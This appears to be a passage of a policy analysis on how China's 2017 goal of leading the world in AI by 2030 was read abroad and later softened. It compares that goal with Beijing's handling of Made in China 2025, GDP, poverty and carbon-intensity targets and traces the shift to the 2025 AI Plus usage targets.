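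Other writers attributed the promise to Xi himself. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, relying on a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, said that Xi reacted personally to the defeat of the world's Go champion, declared that China had to lead in AI, and set the targets for 2020 and 2025. Xi presumably approved the plan, since the Politburo Standing Committee did. But Li Meng, the vice-minister who presented the plan in 2017, traced it to a proposal by academicians, and Xi never states the targets himself in the official texts up to 2022.

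In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise on AI and defence. It had fifteen members, with Schmidt as chairman and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, as vice-chairman. Fortune (2019) counted more than fifty mentions of China in the commission's interim report and noted that Beijing aimed to be a world leader by 2030. The commissioners were still cautious then. Schmidt told reporters that they did not say how far behind China was, and Work said they had tried to avoid a scorecard, according to FedScoop's *China’s lead on some aspects of AI doesn’t mean it’s ahead ‘overall’*.

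The commissioners were more direct in their final report of March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that they took seriously China's aim of overtaking the United States in AI within ten years. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* warned that China could overtake the United States if current trends did not change. The commissioners wanted $40 billion for federal AI research, which Schmidt and Work called a modest down payment, and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. NSCAI's *Chapter 9*, a published summary of the part on competition with China, also recommended a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on new technologies to find areas of cooperation and air concerns.

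The commissioners' prediction that China had a reasonable chance of becoming "the leading center of AI innovation" in the coming decade resembles the Chinese goal, but the notes to that summary do not cite the 2017 plan. They cite newspapers, think-tank reports and an essay by Schmidt, and the text mentions only a "constellation" of Chinese AI plans. Journalists then made the connection. The South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, a report on the commission's findings, added that the 2017 plan was meant to make China an "AI superpower by 2030, surpassing its rivals".

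There seems to be no systematic count of how often people quoted the goal inside and outside China. Foreign commentators certainly quoted it more often than China's top leaders, who did not repeat it in any of the main texts of these years. Chinese ministries, provinces and market researchers used the plan mostly to justify programmes and budgets or to supply a figure for the size of the industry. Americans were more interested in whether China or the United States would come out ahead.

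### The charge of overreading and the reply

Sceptics thought some Americans had reasons to exaggerate the Chinese threat. Fortune (2020) reported that Schmidt and some politicians appeared to be stoking fears of Chinese dominance to create urgency about AI funding, and pointed out that he had a huge holding in Alphabet and investments in AI start-ups. Schmidt had openly called for a national push in 2017, when he compared the moment to the launch of Sputnik. He said "I don't care how we get there", whether Americans acted out of fear or a wish to lead.

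A self-interested reading could still be correct, so the plan's wording and Beijing's priorities matter more. Creemers, who thought that China's leaders cared mainly about problems at home, warned in 2017 against seeing the plan merely as a ploy for world domination. Chan (2026) made a similar point in *China’s Campaign to Steal America’s AI Edge*, written testimony to a US House of Representatives committee. He described the plan as aimed at using AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government, and said that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Xi's long list of uses for AI in 2018 fits this view.

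Kania, who translated the plan with Creemers, had already answered this kind of argument. She accepted that the plan had many domestic purposes but thought China clearly aspired to lead the world in the next generation of AI, and she expected the armed forces to benefit. The newsletter writer Bill Bishop also saw this ambition. On the day of the study session, Bishop (2018) wrote in *Politburo signals more support for economy* that Xi had made clear in his speech China's goal of seizing the commanding heights of AI and becoming self-reliant in its core technologies.

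The reply is convincing about the ambition. Xi talked about winning the initiative from other countries, and a government can want both better hospitals and the top rank. But the sceptics are right about the timetable and whose it was. By 2022 many Americans believed that Xi had promised to overtake the United States by a fixed date, though he had publicly promised nothing so definite. Anyone in Washington who believed this would probably expect him to reject any slowdown before 2030, and might distrust him if he offered one.

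## Other dated Chinese goals that were met, missed or dropped

While Americans were learning about the 2030 AI goal, Chinese officials were trying to get foreigners to forget an older one, the Made in China 2025 manufacturing programme, which American negotiators attacked in 2018. The programme almost disappeared from China's main newspapers that spring and was missing from the premier's work report in March 2019. Three other dated goals also became expensive or awkward before their deadlines, and Chinese leaders dealt with each differently. The goals were to double the economy by 2020, end extreme poverty by the same year, and cut carbon emissions per unit of output by 18 per cent between 2021 and 2025.

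### Made in China 2025

The State Council issued the programme on 8 May 2015 as a notice, the same kind of document as the later AI plan. Like that plan, it has three steps and ends with a goal for China's rank. By 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, China is to be a "manufacturing powerhouse" that leads the development of global manufacturing, according to the translated State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015). The earlier steps are modest, with China joining the manufacturing powers by 2025 and reaching the middle of that group by 2035. Most of the numerical targets in the bilingual version, the State Council's *Made in China (2025)* (2015), were unlikely to cause alarm. They included raising larger manufacturers' research spending from 0.95 per cent of revenue in 2015 to 1.68 per cent in 2025 and bringing broadband to 82 per cent of households.

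Foreign governments objected to the targets for self-sufficiency and market share. The plan called for China to supply 40 per cent of its own critical basic components by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025, according to USITO's *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan*, a summary by an American technology trade group in Beijing. That autumn, an advisory committee led by a vice-premier published a roadmap with more detailed targets. In the English translation, the State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower's *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015), Chinese-made mobile network equipment was to take 80 per cent of the home market and 40 per cent of the world market by 2025. The targets for servers and high-performance computers were the same. The committee expected Chinese chip output to cover 49 per cent of domestic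 demand in 2020 and 75 per cent in 2030.

The foreword to the Chinese original, 国家制造强国建设战略咨询委员会's *《中国制造 2025》重点领域技术路线图* (2015), says ten sectors should strive to reach an "internationally leading position or internationally advanced level" by 2025. The word "or", like "overall" in the AI plan, gave officials room to declare success without being first.

Officials were also vague about whether the roadmap was government policy. When foreign business groups complained in 2016, officials called it "just a think tank exercise", according to an analyst quoted in *As Trade Fight Looms, China Turns Censors on Its Own Policies*, a New York Times report reprinted by WRAL. Two years later, officials were telling Western diplomats that the parts that caused most anger were only proposals from academics, according to a Reuters report by Martina, Yao and Chen (2018), *Facing U.S. blowback, Beijing softens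 'Made in China 2025' message*. Few foreigners believed this, because the roadmap's committee was under a vice-premier. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce, notes that most observers treated the roadmap as political guidance with backing from the highest levels.

The dispute escalated in March 2018, when the US Trade Representative published its investigation of Chinese trade practices. Laskai's *Why Does Everyone Hate Made in China 2025?* counts 116 mentions or citations of the programme in the report. In April the Trump administration announced tariffs on 50 billion dollars of Chinese goods. At first Beijing seemed ready to defend the programme. In May, The China Project's *China will not back down on Made in China 2025* cited a newspaper report that Vice-Premier Liu He would not give way on it in Washington the following week.

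State media then largely stopped using the name. *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?*, Chen's study for the think tank MacroPolo, collected every article that mentioned it in Xinhua and People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, from June 2014 to June 2019. The two outlets published more than 1,400 between 2015 and 2017, and over four a day at the peak. From 17 May 2018 the coverage nearly stopped, with about 40 articles in the following year. The cut-off may have been a little less sudden than Chen's date suggests, because Reuters searched Xinhua's Chinese news and found the last mention on 5 June 2018. A leaked directive confirmed that the propaganda authorities had ordered the media to stop mentioning the name.

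Beijing may have got something in return, as Trump offered relief that same week to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that Washington had cut off from American parts. Chen thinks the two moves could be connected but cannot show it. He points out that the Americans wanted China to stop subsidising the industries in the programme, and did not seem to be asking for silence about it. He calls what they got a "concession in perception".

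The name disappeared from official documents more slowly. In 2016 the State Council had promised priority support to local governments that pushed Made in China 2025. New guidance in December 2018 tied that support to results in industrial growth and upgrading and left out the name, according to Reuters' *Beijing eases back on "Made in China 2025" amid trade talks* (2018). On 5 March 2019 Premier Li Keqiang's 35-page work report omitted the name for the first time in three years. Huang Shouhong, who led the drafting, explained that "space was limited", according to Lingling Wei's Wall Street Journal report *Beijing Drops Contentious 'Made in China 2025' Slogan, but Policy Remains* (2019). The planning commission's report, issued the same day as Li's, also omitted the name, the Macau Daily Times noted.

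In the same speech Li promised support for new-generation information technology, high-end equipment, biomedicine and new-energy cars, all sectors from the programme. The government's science and technology budget rose 13.4 per cent to 354 billion yuan that year, according to *Beijing vows to upgrade country’s manufacturing in ‘two sessions’ conference* (Meng, 2019). A local official told Wei that he and his colleagues had been told not to use the programme's name because Americans disliked it, but that the money for important industries would of course continue. The industry minister promised to stop favouring state-owned companies over private ones, but Wei saw few signs that subsidies would fall much.

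State support mostly grew. Rhodium Group found that tax breaks for innovation rose by an average of 28.8 per cent a year between 2018 and 2022, and state-backed investment funds grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020. But direct grants to listed companies grew more slowly than the economy after 2015, and firms outside the programme's sectors received at least as much as those within them. The Chamber of Commerce had criticised the programme since 2017 and had an interest in showing that it survived, but the figures on grants suggest that Rhodium did not simply collect evidence for that view.

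The programme's results varied by industry and often depended on how self-sufficiency was defined. China aimed to make 60 per cent of its high-tech ship equipment by 2020 but had reached only 30 per cent by 2022, according to The Diplomat (2025). It met its goal of supplying 95 per cent of the home market for farm machinery, though foreign companies still supplied 80 per cent of the high-end machines in 2024. Rhodium Group identifies three meanings of self-sufficiency in the roadmap: goods made in China, goods made by Chinese firms, and goods whose parts are also Chinese. One executive said that officials had quietly told companies that foreign firms' factories in China could count towards self-sufficiency.

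There is little sign that any Chinese leader suffered at home for the retreat. Wei reported that Xi was trying to placate people who thought China was conceding too much to Washington. But the best-known public critic, the former finance minister Lou Jiwei, objected to the programme itself. He called it a waste of taxpayers' money and thought officials should never have named the year 2025 because they could not foresee which industries would succeed (Lo 2019, *‘Made in China 2025’ all talk, no action*). A Western diplomat told Reuters that some officials privately agreed that publicising the programme so loudly had been a mistake.

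Censorship presumably reduced what Fearon calls the audience cost in advance, by limiting what the Chinese public read. Duan (2018), in *Hedging Against the Unknown*, describes strong pressure on both governments not to look weak in the trade dispute, and strict controls that confined Chinese commentary to the most authoritative state-linked outlets. The New York Times reporters suggested that the motive was to keep public outrage from limiting what Chinese negotiators could offer. China's leaders had less control over foreign opinion. Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell, told Wei that the speeches of March 2019 seemed to confirm American hardliners' belief that China would not change.

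### Two promises for 2020

The promise to double the economy came from a higher authority. In his report to the 18th Party Congress in November 2012, the outgoing leader Hu Jintao said that by 2020 China should double its GDP and its people's income per head from 2010 levels. This was part of a larger goal of building a "moderately prosperous society" by the Party's centenary in 2021. The thirteenth five-year plan, for 2016 to 2020, repeated the promise and turned it into an expected target of more than 6.5 per cent growth a year.

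Doubling in ten years takes average annual growth of about 7.2 per cent. China grew faster than that until 2014 and more slowly afterwards. Official growth rates imply that the economy was about 1.89 times its 2010 size by the end of 2019, so it needed to grow by a little under 6 per cent in 2020. Then Covid-19 closed much of the country, and output in the first quarter of 2020 was 6.8 per cent lower than a year earlier.

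On 22 May 2020 Li told the legislature that the government would set no growth target for the year because the pandemic and world trade were too unpredictable. Xi defended the decision the same day in a meeting with delegates from Inner Mongolia. He said the target would have been about 6 per cent without the epidemic, but that insisting on a number would have pushed officials into heavy stimulus. The economy grew by a little over 2 per cent in 2020 and finished the decade at about 1.94 times its 2010 size, about 3 per cent short of doubling.

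Officials said little about missing the GDP target. That October the Central Committee announced that it expected GDP to pass 100 trillion yuan in 2020, a figure in current prices that was not part of Hu's promise. Income per head did double, by the official statistics. On 1 July 2021 Xi declared that China had built a moderately prosperous society, although GDP had not doubled. The next five-year plan set no numerical target for average growth and left the government to propose a target each year. The miss had no visible political consequences, probably because everyone in China could see why the country had missed the target and most other large economies had done worse.

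Xi was much less flexible about the deadline for ending rural poverty. On 6 March 2020, with Wuhan still locked down, he told officials that lifting every poor rural resident out of poverty by the end of the year was a solemn promise by the Party centre, with no room for retreat or flexibility. The Central Committee and the State Council had set the goal jointly in November 2015, and the thirteenth five-year plan made it a binding target covering 55.75 million people. About 5.5 million of them were still poor when the pandemic began.

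The government could check this goal because it had written the definition of poverty. It counted rural residents as poor if they had less than 2,300 yuan a year at 2010 prices, or about 4,000 yuan by 2020. Local cadres had registered poor households by name in 2014. Before officials could remove a family from the register, it also needed enough food and clothing, schooling for its children, basic medical care and a safe house. A county could leave the national list of 832 poor counties when fewer than 2 per cent of its rural people were poor, or 3 per cent in western China, and the provincial government approved the change after inspections.

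This gave planners a target they could divide among the provinces, as they had done with energy savings. The leaders of 22 provinces signed pledges to Beijing, and governments at all levels spent nearly 1.6 trillion yuan in dedicated funds over eight years. In November 2020 Guizhou province took the last nine counties off the poverty list. On 25 February 2021 Xi announced a "complete victory" and said that 98.99 million rural people had escaped poverty since he took office.

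The size of the success depends on where the poverty line is drawn. Li Keqiang had said the previous May that some 600 million Chinese had incomes of only about 1,000 yuan a month, a remark widely repeated online. This was consistent with Xi's claim, since 12,000 yuan a year was about three times the poverty line. But the government could not have held the ceremony in 2021 if it had chosen even a moderately higher line or counted poor people in the cities.

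It seems at least as likely that Chinese leaders keep the targets they can practically meet as that they keep binding targets and abandon expected ones. With enough money and officials, the state could find 5.5 million people listed by name and raise their incomes in nine months, but it could not have produced nearly 6 per cent growth in 2020 without a great deal of new debt.

### The carbon target

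The carbon target was also binding, and the government missed it. The fourteenth five-year plan, which the legislature approved in March 2021, called for an 18 per cent cut by 2025 in carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide an economy emits per unit of output. Planners had used such targets since the plan for 2011 to 2015, which called for a 17 per cent cut, and the next plan called for 18 per cent, according to the Center for Global Sustainability (2026) at the University of Maryland.

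Because the target is a ratio, emissions can rise while the country meets it. China's economy grew by about 30 per cent over the five years, so an 18 per cent cut in intensity would have allowed emissions to grow by almost 7 per cent (1.30 × 0.82 ≈ 1.07). According to the original official statistics, they grew by twice as much, which implied a cut in intensity of only 12.4 per cent.

The shortfall was publicly known as it grew. AFP's *China missed key climate target last year* (2025) reported that carbon intensity fell by 3.4 per cent in 2024, against a goal of 3.9 per cent. Heavy industry had led growth during and after the pandemic, and cutting its energy use would have further slowed a weak economy. In September 2025 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, acknowledged that the targets had become "more challenging" and blamed the pandemic and trade tensions.

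Six months later, in the fifteenth five-year plan published in March 2026, the government reported that intensity had fallen by 17.7 per cent, leaving almost no shortfall. In *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, an analysis for the website Carbon Brief, Myllyvirta (2026) used the published figures to show that the government had changed its measure. The old measure counted all fossil fuels, including coal and oil that chemical plants turn into products. The new one leaves out those feedstocks and adds emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making. Both changes made the reported fall larger, because the chemical industry had boomed and cement output had fallen by 30 per cent in a property slump.

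Myllyvirta then tried to reproduce the new figure. On the old measure, annual emissions rose by 1,430 million tonnes between 2020 and 2025. Adjusting for cement, metals, plastics and waste burning reduced the rise to about 1,070 million tonnes, but the government's figure of 17.7 per cent implied a rise of only 690 million. He could not account for the remaining 380 million tonnes and suspected that officials were missing part of the chemical industry's emissions. The government has not published the new definition in full, so its statisticians may have an explanation.

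Energy Connects' *China Sets Cautious Climate Target as Carbon Deadline Looms* reported that the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air also put the cut at about 12 per cent on the old method. Myllyvirta works at the centre, so this is hardly independent confirmation, but the old method was simple enough for anyone with the energy statistics to repeat the calculation.

A Dialogue Earth commentary defending the change concedes that its timing makes the 2021–2025 result look closer to the target, but argues that it is logical to include cement while it is shrinking, since any later rebound will then count against the next target. This is a reasonable case for a wider measure, but it does not explain why officials judged a target from 2021 by a measure that appeared in 2026. Climate Action Tracker, which rates countries' climate policies, says the revision weakens the target and makes progress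 harder to follow.

The new plan asks for a further 17 per cent cut by 2030 on the changed basis, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (Patel, 2026). China has also promised other governments that its intensity will be more than 65 per cent below the 2005 level by that year. Myllyvirta calculates that emissions would have had to fall after 2025 to keep that promise on the old measure, but can rise a little on the new one. Apart from Huang's awkward admission and some criticism from analysts abroad, the officials responsible seem to have faced no visible consequences. Even on the new measure, though, the government reported a cut of 17.7 per cent, narrowly missing a binding target.

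### Dropping a slogan and dropping a policy

| | Made in China 2025 | Doubling GDP by 2020 | Ending extreme poverty by 2020 | Carbon intensity, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | State Council notice, 2015 | Party congress report, 2012 | Central Committee and State Council, 2015 | Five-year plan approved by the legislature, 2021 |
| Kind of target | World standing, with market-share figures in an advisory roadmap | Expected | Binding | Binding |
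| Pressure against it | US tariffs and foreign complaints | The pandemic | The pandemic | Energy-heavy growth and a weak economy |
| What happened to the wording | Name nearly gone from state media from May 2018 and absent from the March 2019 work report | No growth target for 2020; officials pointed to 100 trillion yuan | Kept in full | Percentage kept, measure changed; 17% in the next plan |
| Result | Mixed; state support continued | About 3% short | Declared met in February 2021 | 12.4% on the old measure, 17.7% on the new, against 18% |
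| Visible political cost | Little at home; more distrust in Washington | None apparent | None; Xi took the credit | Little; a minister's admission and criticism abroad |

Made in China 2025 most resembles the 2030 AI goal. The two plans took a similar form, and both became better known in Washington than Beijing probably wanted. Going by what happened in 2018, Beijing could stop mentioning the 2030 goal within weeks if the wording caused trouble. Dropping it would be easier than dropping Made in China 2025, because Li had featured that name in his work reports for three years, while the top leaders had hardly ever repeated the AI goal.

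But a limit on frontier AI would restrict what Chinese companies build, whatever officials call the policy. The United States asked for a change of that kind in 2018, when it wanted China to end its subsidies, and China did not end them. This is some evidence that Beijing would not give up the substance of its AI policy under pressure. However, Washington was using tariffs to try to make China alone change its economic system. Agreed limits on frontier AI would also bind American companies, which led in the most capable models when the 2017 plan came out. A government that refused to change its economic system under tariffs could still accept limits that applied to both countries.

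The two plans also set different kinds of targets. China was using the subsidies that Washington attacked to reach the market shares in the roadmap, so giving them up would have meant missing those targets. Companies could reach the AI plan's yuan targets by selling cameras, software and robots, perhaps without the most advanced models.

Doubling GDP is the only one of the four goals that the leadership openly abandoned in substance. Xi explained the decision in his own name and faced no political consequences. But the growth was already out of reach, and he was unwilling to pursue it at the expense of everything else. China did not, in any of the four cases, give up an achievable goal as part of a bargain with other countries, which a cap on AI capabilities might require.

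The poverty campaign shows that some goals do bind Chinese leaders. Xi had called the poverty goal a solemn promise and publicly associated himself with it for years, and he refused to use the pandemic as an excuse for missing it. He never spoke of the 2030 AI goal this way in the main official texts up to 2022.

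## 2023 to 2025: from leading in AI to using it everywhere

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Eight weeks later the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. When China issued its plan in 2017, the best-known AI systems recognised speech and faces. Now the most admired AI was a general model that could write, translate and program. Companies trained such models on thousands of the chips that the United States had just restricted.

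The chip controls were a bigger obstacle to building frontier AI than to using AI. Training a frontier model takes thousands of the best chips working together for weeks, while a hospital using a finished model to draft its notes needs a small share of one chip, and an older chip may do. Serving hundreds of millions of people takes many chips, but they can be slower and spread across different cities. Between 2023 and 2025 Chinese leaders focused more and more on spreading AI through the economy, probably partly because of the chip shortage. They had wanted AI in factories and clinics since 2017, so this was more a change of emphasis than of direction.

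### General AI reaches the Politburo

The Politburo first responded to ChatGPT with one sentence in the statement on its April 2023 economic meeting. It called for attention to developing general AI and preventing risks, and for an "innovation ecosystem". According to Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, no published account of a Politburo meeting had promoted general AI before. The sentence did not include a target date or compare China with other countries.

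Western readers may have read too much into the sentence. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually a hypothetical system that matches people at most mental work, or general-purpose AI, which would include ChatGPT. Jiang and Feng used "AGI" in their South China Morning Post report on the meeting and led with the leaders' worries about its risks. But in the passage translated in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, the leaders had just discussed electric cars, charging stations and the power grid, and they seem to have treated general AI as one more promising industry.

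Beijing's city government, which oversees many of China's leading AI companies, turned the sentence into policy within weeks. It called the need for computing power "urgent" and planned to pool and subsidise chips through a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, and to use spare capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. It also wanted independent bodies to test large models, and more research on "intent alignment", or methods for making a model do what people intend. Heide saw the concern about chips as a sign that the American controls were already hindering the new policy.

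At the end of May 2023, Xi chaired a national security meeting at which the leadership warned of the risks of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023) described a tension between the government's determination to lead the world in advanced technology and its fear of social and political harm. The concerns the Party published from the meeting included political security, so a model escaping human control was not its only worry, or even its main one.

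On 18 October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The published text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), does not repeat the 2030 goal. The omission is weak evidence that the goal had changed, because a promise to lead the world would have been tactless in a document that offered developing countries an equal place. China called for testing based on levels of risk, AI that always remains under human control, and talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It also claimed an equal right for every country to develop AI, and opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. A Chinese negotiator could cite the call for testing to support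 some limits on frontier AI, and the equal right to develop AI to reject any limits that left American companies permanently ahead.

### AI Plus in 2024

Premier Li Qiang launched the AI Plus initiative in his March 2024 work report, in one clause of a paragraph on the digital economy. In the Chinese government's bilingual text, the year's main targets cover growth, jobs, grain and energy, but not AI. Li said the government would consolidate China's "leading position" in internet-connected electric cars, but he did not repeat the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

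In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that by custom deals with economic reform. In the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), it promised to finish its reforms by 2029, the eightieth anniversary of the People's Republic, and to "basically" achieve socialist modernisation by 2035. Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* counted four mentions of AI. The Committee listed AI as one of eight strategic industries, including aerospace and biomedicine, and promised better management of generative AI, more international cooperation, and a system of oversight for AI safety.

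The resolution was a list of reforms, so its drafters had little reason to include a target for AI. The safety clause was more surprising. Bit Wise quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calling it the clearest sign so far that concern about AI safety had reached the top leadership. In his published explanation of the resolution, Xi complained that China still relied too heavily on core technologies that others controlled.

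By the time Li gave his next work report, in March 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had become world-famous with a model it released that January. Li again made no promise about China's rank. According to the Chinese government's *Chinese robots show skills* (2025), he promised support for the wide use of large models, and for AI phones, computers, cars and robots. Chen Changsheng, a deputy head of the team that drafted the report, said the government wanted to make the most of AI breakthroughs by combining them with China's manufacturing strength and large market, according to China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*.

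### Xi's speech of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, six and a half years after the first. In Xinhua's published account, Xi again mentioned neither the 2017 plan nor the year 2030, but he sounded as competitive as he had in 2018. In CSET's translation, he said that China had to make breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "win superiority in the field of AI". Bill Bishop's newsletter, Sinocism, uses the milder "gain the advantage". The Chinese word, 优势 (*youshi*), can mean either, and a country can have an advantage in some areas without leading in all of them.

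Xi thought China had made a "comprehensive and systematic leap" in AI, but he also told officials to face the gaps "head-on". He wanted the country to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, and to build a system of AI hardware and software that it could control itself. Bishop saw this as more bad news for Nvidia, the American chip company. Xi said China's advantages were plentiful data, a complete range of industries, many places to apply AI, and a huge market. All of these would help China more in using AI than in inventing it.

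Helen Toner of CSET, commenting on the session in DigiChina's *Forum*, was struck by how little had changed since earlier Party statements. Xinhua's account did not mention large language models, AI agents or AGI. Zheng Nanning, the expert who lectured the Politburo, had made his name in computer vision and pattern recognition. Toner thought the leaders were aware of the newer issues, since the government had been busy regulating generative AI, but might not want to emphasise them, at least in public.

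The passage on risk had changed more. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities, and he called for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment considered this Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety so far. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, noted that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in a document of this kind. They were more cautious about its effect, because Chinese agencies already had detailed plans for safety standards and Xi had named no specific technology or danger. Four months later, though, State Council officials used his wording in an instruction to every province and ministry.

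### Rates of use in place of a rank

In July 2025 the Chinese government published another document for foreign readers, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The year 2030 appears in it only in the name of the United Nations' development agenda. Officials urged "leading countries in AI", in the plural, to help poorer countries with computing infrastructure, joint laboratories and training. They proposed assessing risks, creating a system for testing AI and sharing information about safety threats, but no limits on what developers could build.

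The more important text, written for officials at home, came a month later. In its opinions on AI Plus, dated 21 August, the State Council (2025) set out three steps, as it had in 2017. By 2027 China is to integrate AI deeply with science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, governance and international cooperation. It is also to reach a usage rate above 70 per cent for "intelligent terminals", such as AI phones, connected cars and robots, and for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. By 2030 the rate is to pass 90 per cent, and the "intelligent economy" is to be a major source of growth. By 2035 China is to have entered a new stage as an intelligent economy and society.

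| | 2017 plan | AI Plus opinions, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China's standing in AI | Level with the world's advanced countries by 2020; some technology world-leading by 2025; world-leading overall by 2030 | No goal |
| Size of the industry | Core industry over 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030 | Core industries "growing rapidly" by 2027; no figure in yuan |
| Use of AI at home | No rate | Over 70% by 2027; over 90% by 2030 |
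| Laws and safety | First system of laws, and ability to assess and control safety, by 2025; fuller system by 2030 | Better laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response; no date |
| Final date | 2030 | 2035 |
| Body in charge | Office in the science ministry | National Development and Reform Commission |

The State Council kept 2030 as a deadline, but now promised that nearly everyone in China would be using AI by then. The first step is to integrate AI with the six fields, and the Chinese word used there, 率先 (*shuaixian*), can mean simply that these fields are to go first. The English translation, in which China is to "take the lead" in this integration, might still suggest the old rivalry.

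The 2017 plan already called for using AI. In the translation by Creemers and colleagues, the sentence that promises world-leading AI by 2030 also promises "visible results" in the intelligent economy and intelligent society. In 2025 the State Council did not repeat the promise of world-leading AI, but it made the promise about the economy and society much more ambitious and moved its completion to 2035, the year by which the Party had already promised to basically achieve socialist modernisation.

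Like the figures in yuan, the new rates are less exact than they look, because the State Council did not say what they are percentages of. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 adults in a town own phones with an AI assistant and 300 of them use it in a given week. The rate of use is 90 per cent if officials count owners and 30 per cent if they count users. If they count owners, phone makers could bring about most of the increase by building assistants into new phones, because people who replace their phones every few years would have one by 2030 whether or not they wanted it.

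Planners could divide a national target for AI use among the provinces, as they once did with energy savings. The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates the AI Plus programme, could tell one province to reach 95 per cent use and another 85, and judge their officials by the result. The State Council set no such quotas in August 2025, and told local governments to adapt the programme to their own conditions. It also called for propaganda to build a social consensus around AI, as it had in 2017.

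The State Council still wanted progress in advanced AI, including breakthroughs in chips and very large computing clusters, new model designs, and more efficient ways to train and run models. It encouraged researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories", much as Xi had told scientists in 2018 to enter the "no man's land" of the field. But it did not say how good Chinese models should be by any date, or how they should compare with American ones.

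Two months later, at its Fourth Plenum, the Central Committee adopted recommendations for the new five-year plan, which the legislature would turn into a fuller text the following March. In the official English version on the Fujian government's website (2025), the Committee said it would advance AI Plus "across the board" and strive for "the edge in AI industrial application". The Chinese word translated as "the edge" is 制高点, which is translated as "commanding heights" in the 2017 plan and "high ground" in Xi's 2018 speech. Xi had used it for core AI technology, while the Committee used it for the use of AI by industry and also for science and technology in general.

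The Committee did not give 2030 as a date for leading in AI. It hoped that China would keep pace or lead in "many more fields" of technology by the end of the plan, without naming the fields. It did repeat other dated goals, saying that China would reach its peak in carbon emissions before 2030 "as scheduled" and that the armed forces would meet their centenary goals by 2027.

### Softened, or taken for granted?

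Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who also contributed to the DigiChina collection, makes the best case that the goal has softened. She argued that Beijing sees its competition with the United States as one it can win by adopting AI, not as a race to "elusive" AGI. As evidence, she pointed out that after ChatGPT the government worked on market reforms and on wider access to data and computing power, rather than putting its main resources behind a few chosen companies. On this view, leadership in AI would come to mean having the most productive economy, and a Chinese government could claim it without having the best model.

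In *Toward a smart economy*, Ma Si (2026), a journalist at the state-owned China Daily, described a similar change. He wrote that people had long viewed AI in terms of technical breakthroughs and benchmark scores, and that it was now becoming the foundation of industrial growth. Because he was explaining official policy, his article is better evidence of how the government wanted to present the change than of what its leaders privately wanted.

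Others thought the ambition was intact. Kevin Neville, a researcher, thought Xi's April speech echoed the 2017 plan's aims, including leadership in innovation, with more urgency because of the American chip controls. Paul Triolo, one of the plan's first translators, thought China's leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and summed up their position as "game on for AI supremacy". If they are right, Xi and the State Council had no need to repeat the 2030 goal, because everyone who mattered already knew it. The China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an entry in a legal database, also lists the plan as still valid, though such entries can go out of date.

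None of these commentators discussed the 2030 date. They disagreed less than it might seem, since Loke did not deny that China was competing with the United States and Triolo did not claim that Xi had promised a victory by 2030. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute took a position between them. She thought Chinese policymakers were tacitly willing to see AGI developed if it was useful to the economy and had basic safety mechanisms.

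Xi and the Central Committee had not repeated the 2030 goal in the main texts before ChatGPT, so their failure to do so afterwards is not evidence of a change. They may also have learned from the trouble over Made in China 2025 to avoid making such promises publicly. The State Council's texts are more informative because it issued the goal in the first place. In August 2025 it set new AI targets for 2030 without citing the 2017 plan or mentioning China's rank. If it took the goal for granted, it could easily have added a line about it, as the Central Committee did for the carbon peak in October.

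The 2030 goal therefore seems to have weakened as an instruction to officials. A provincial governor reading the two documents in late 2025 would have understood that Beijing expected him to spread AI, but the newer one did not mention overtaking anyone. Xi still wanted an advantage in AI as much as before, though he had never set a date for it.

### Whether China met the 2025 step

The second step of the 2017 plan was due by the end of 2025, and China easily met its target of 400 billion yuan for the core AI industry. Early in 2026, industry ministry officials put the 2025 figure at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, which is also above the 1 trillion target for 2030. The core industry still had no official definition, but it would have met the 2025 target even if officials had overstated its size threefold. The target of 5 trillion yuan for related industries is harder to check, because almost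 any company that uses AI might count. China also exceeded the five-year plan's target for the core industries of the digital economy to reach 10 per cent of GDP. Li Qiang reported a share above 10.5 per cent, according to CGTN, but that includes telecoms and other digital businesses as well as AI.

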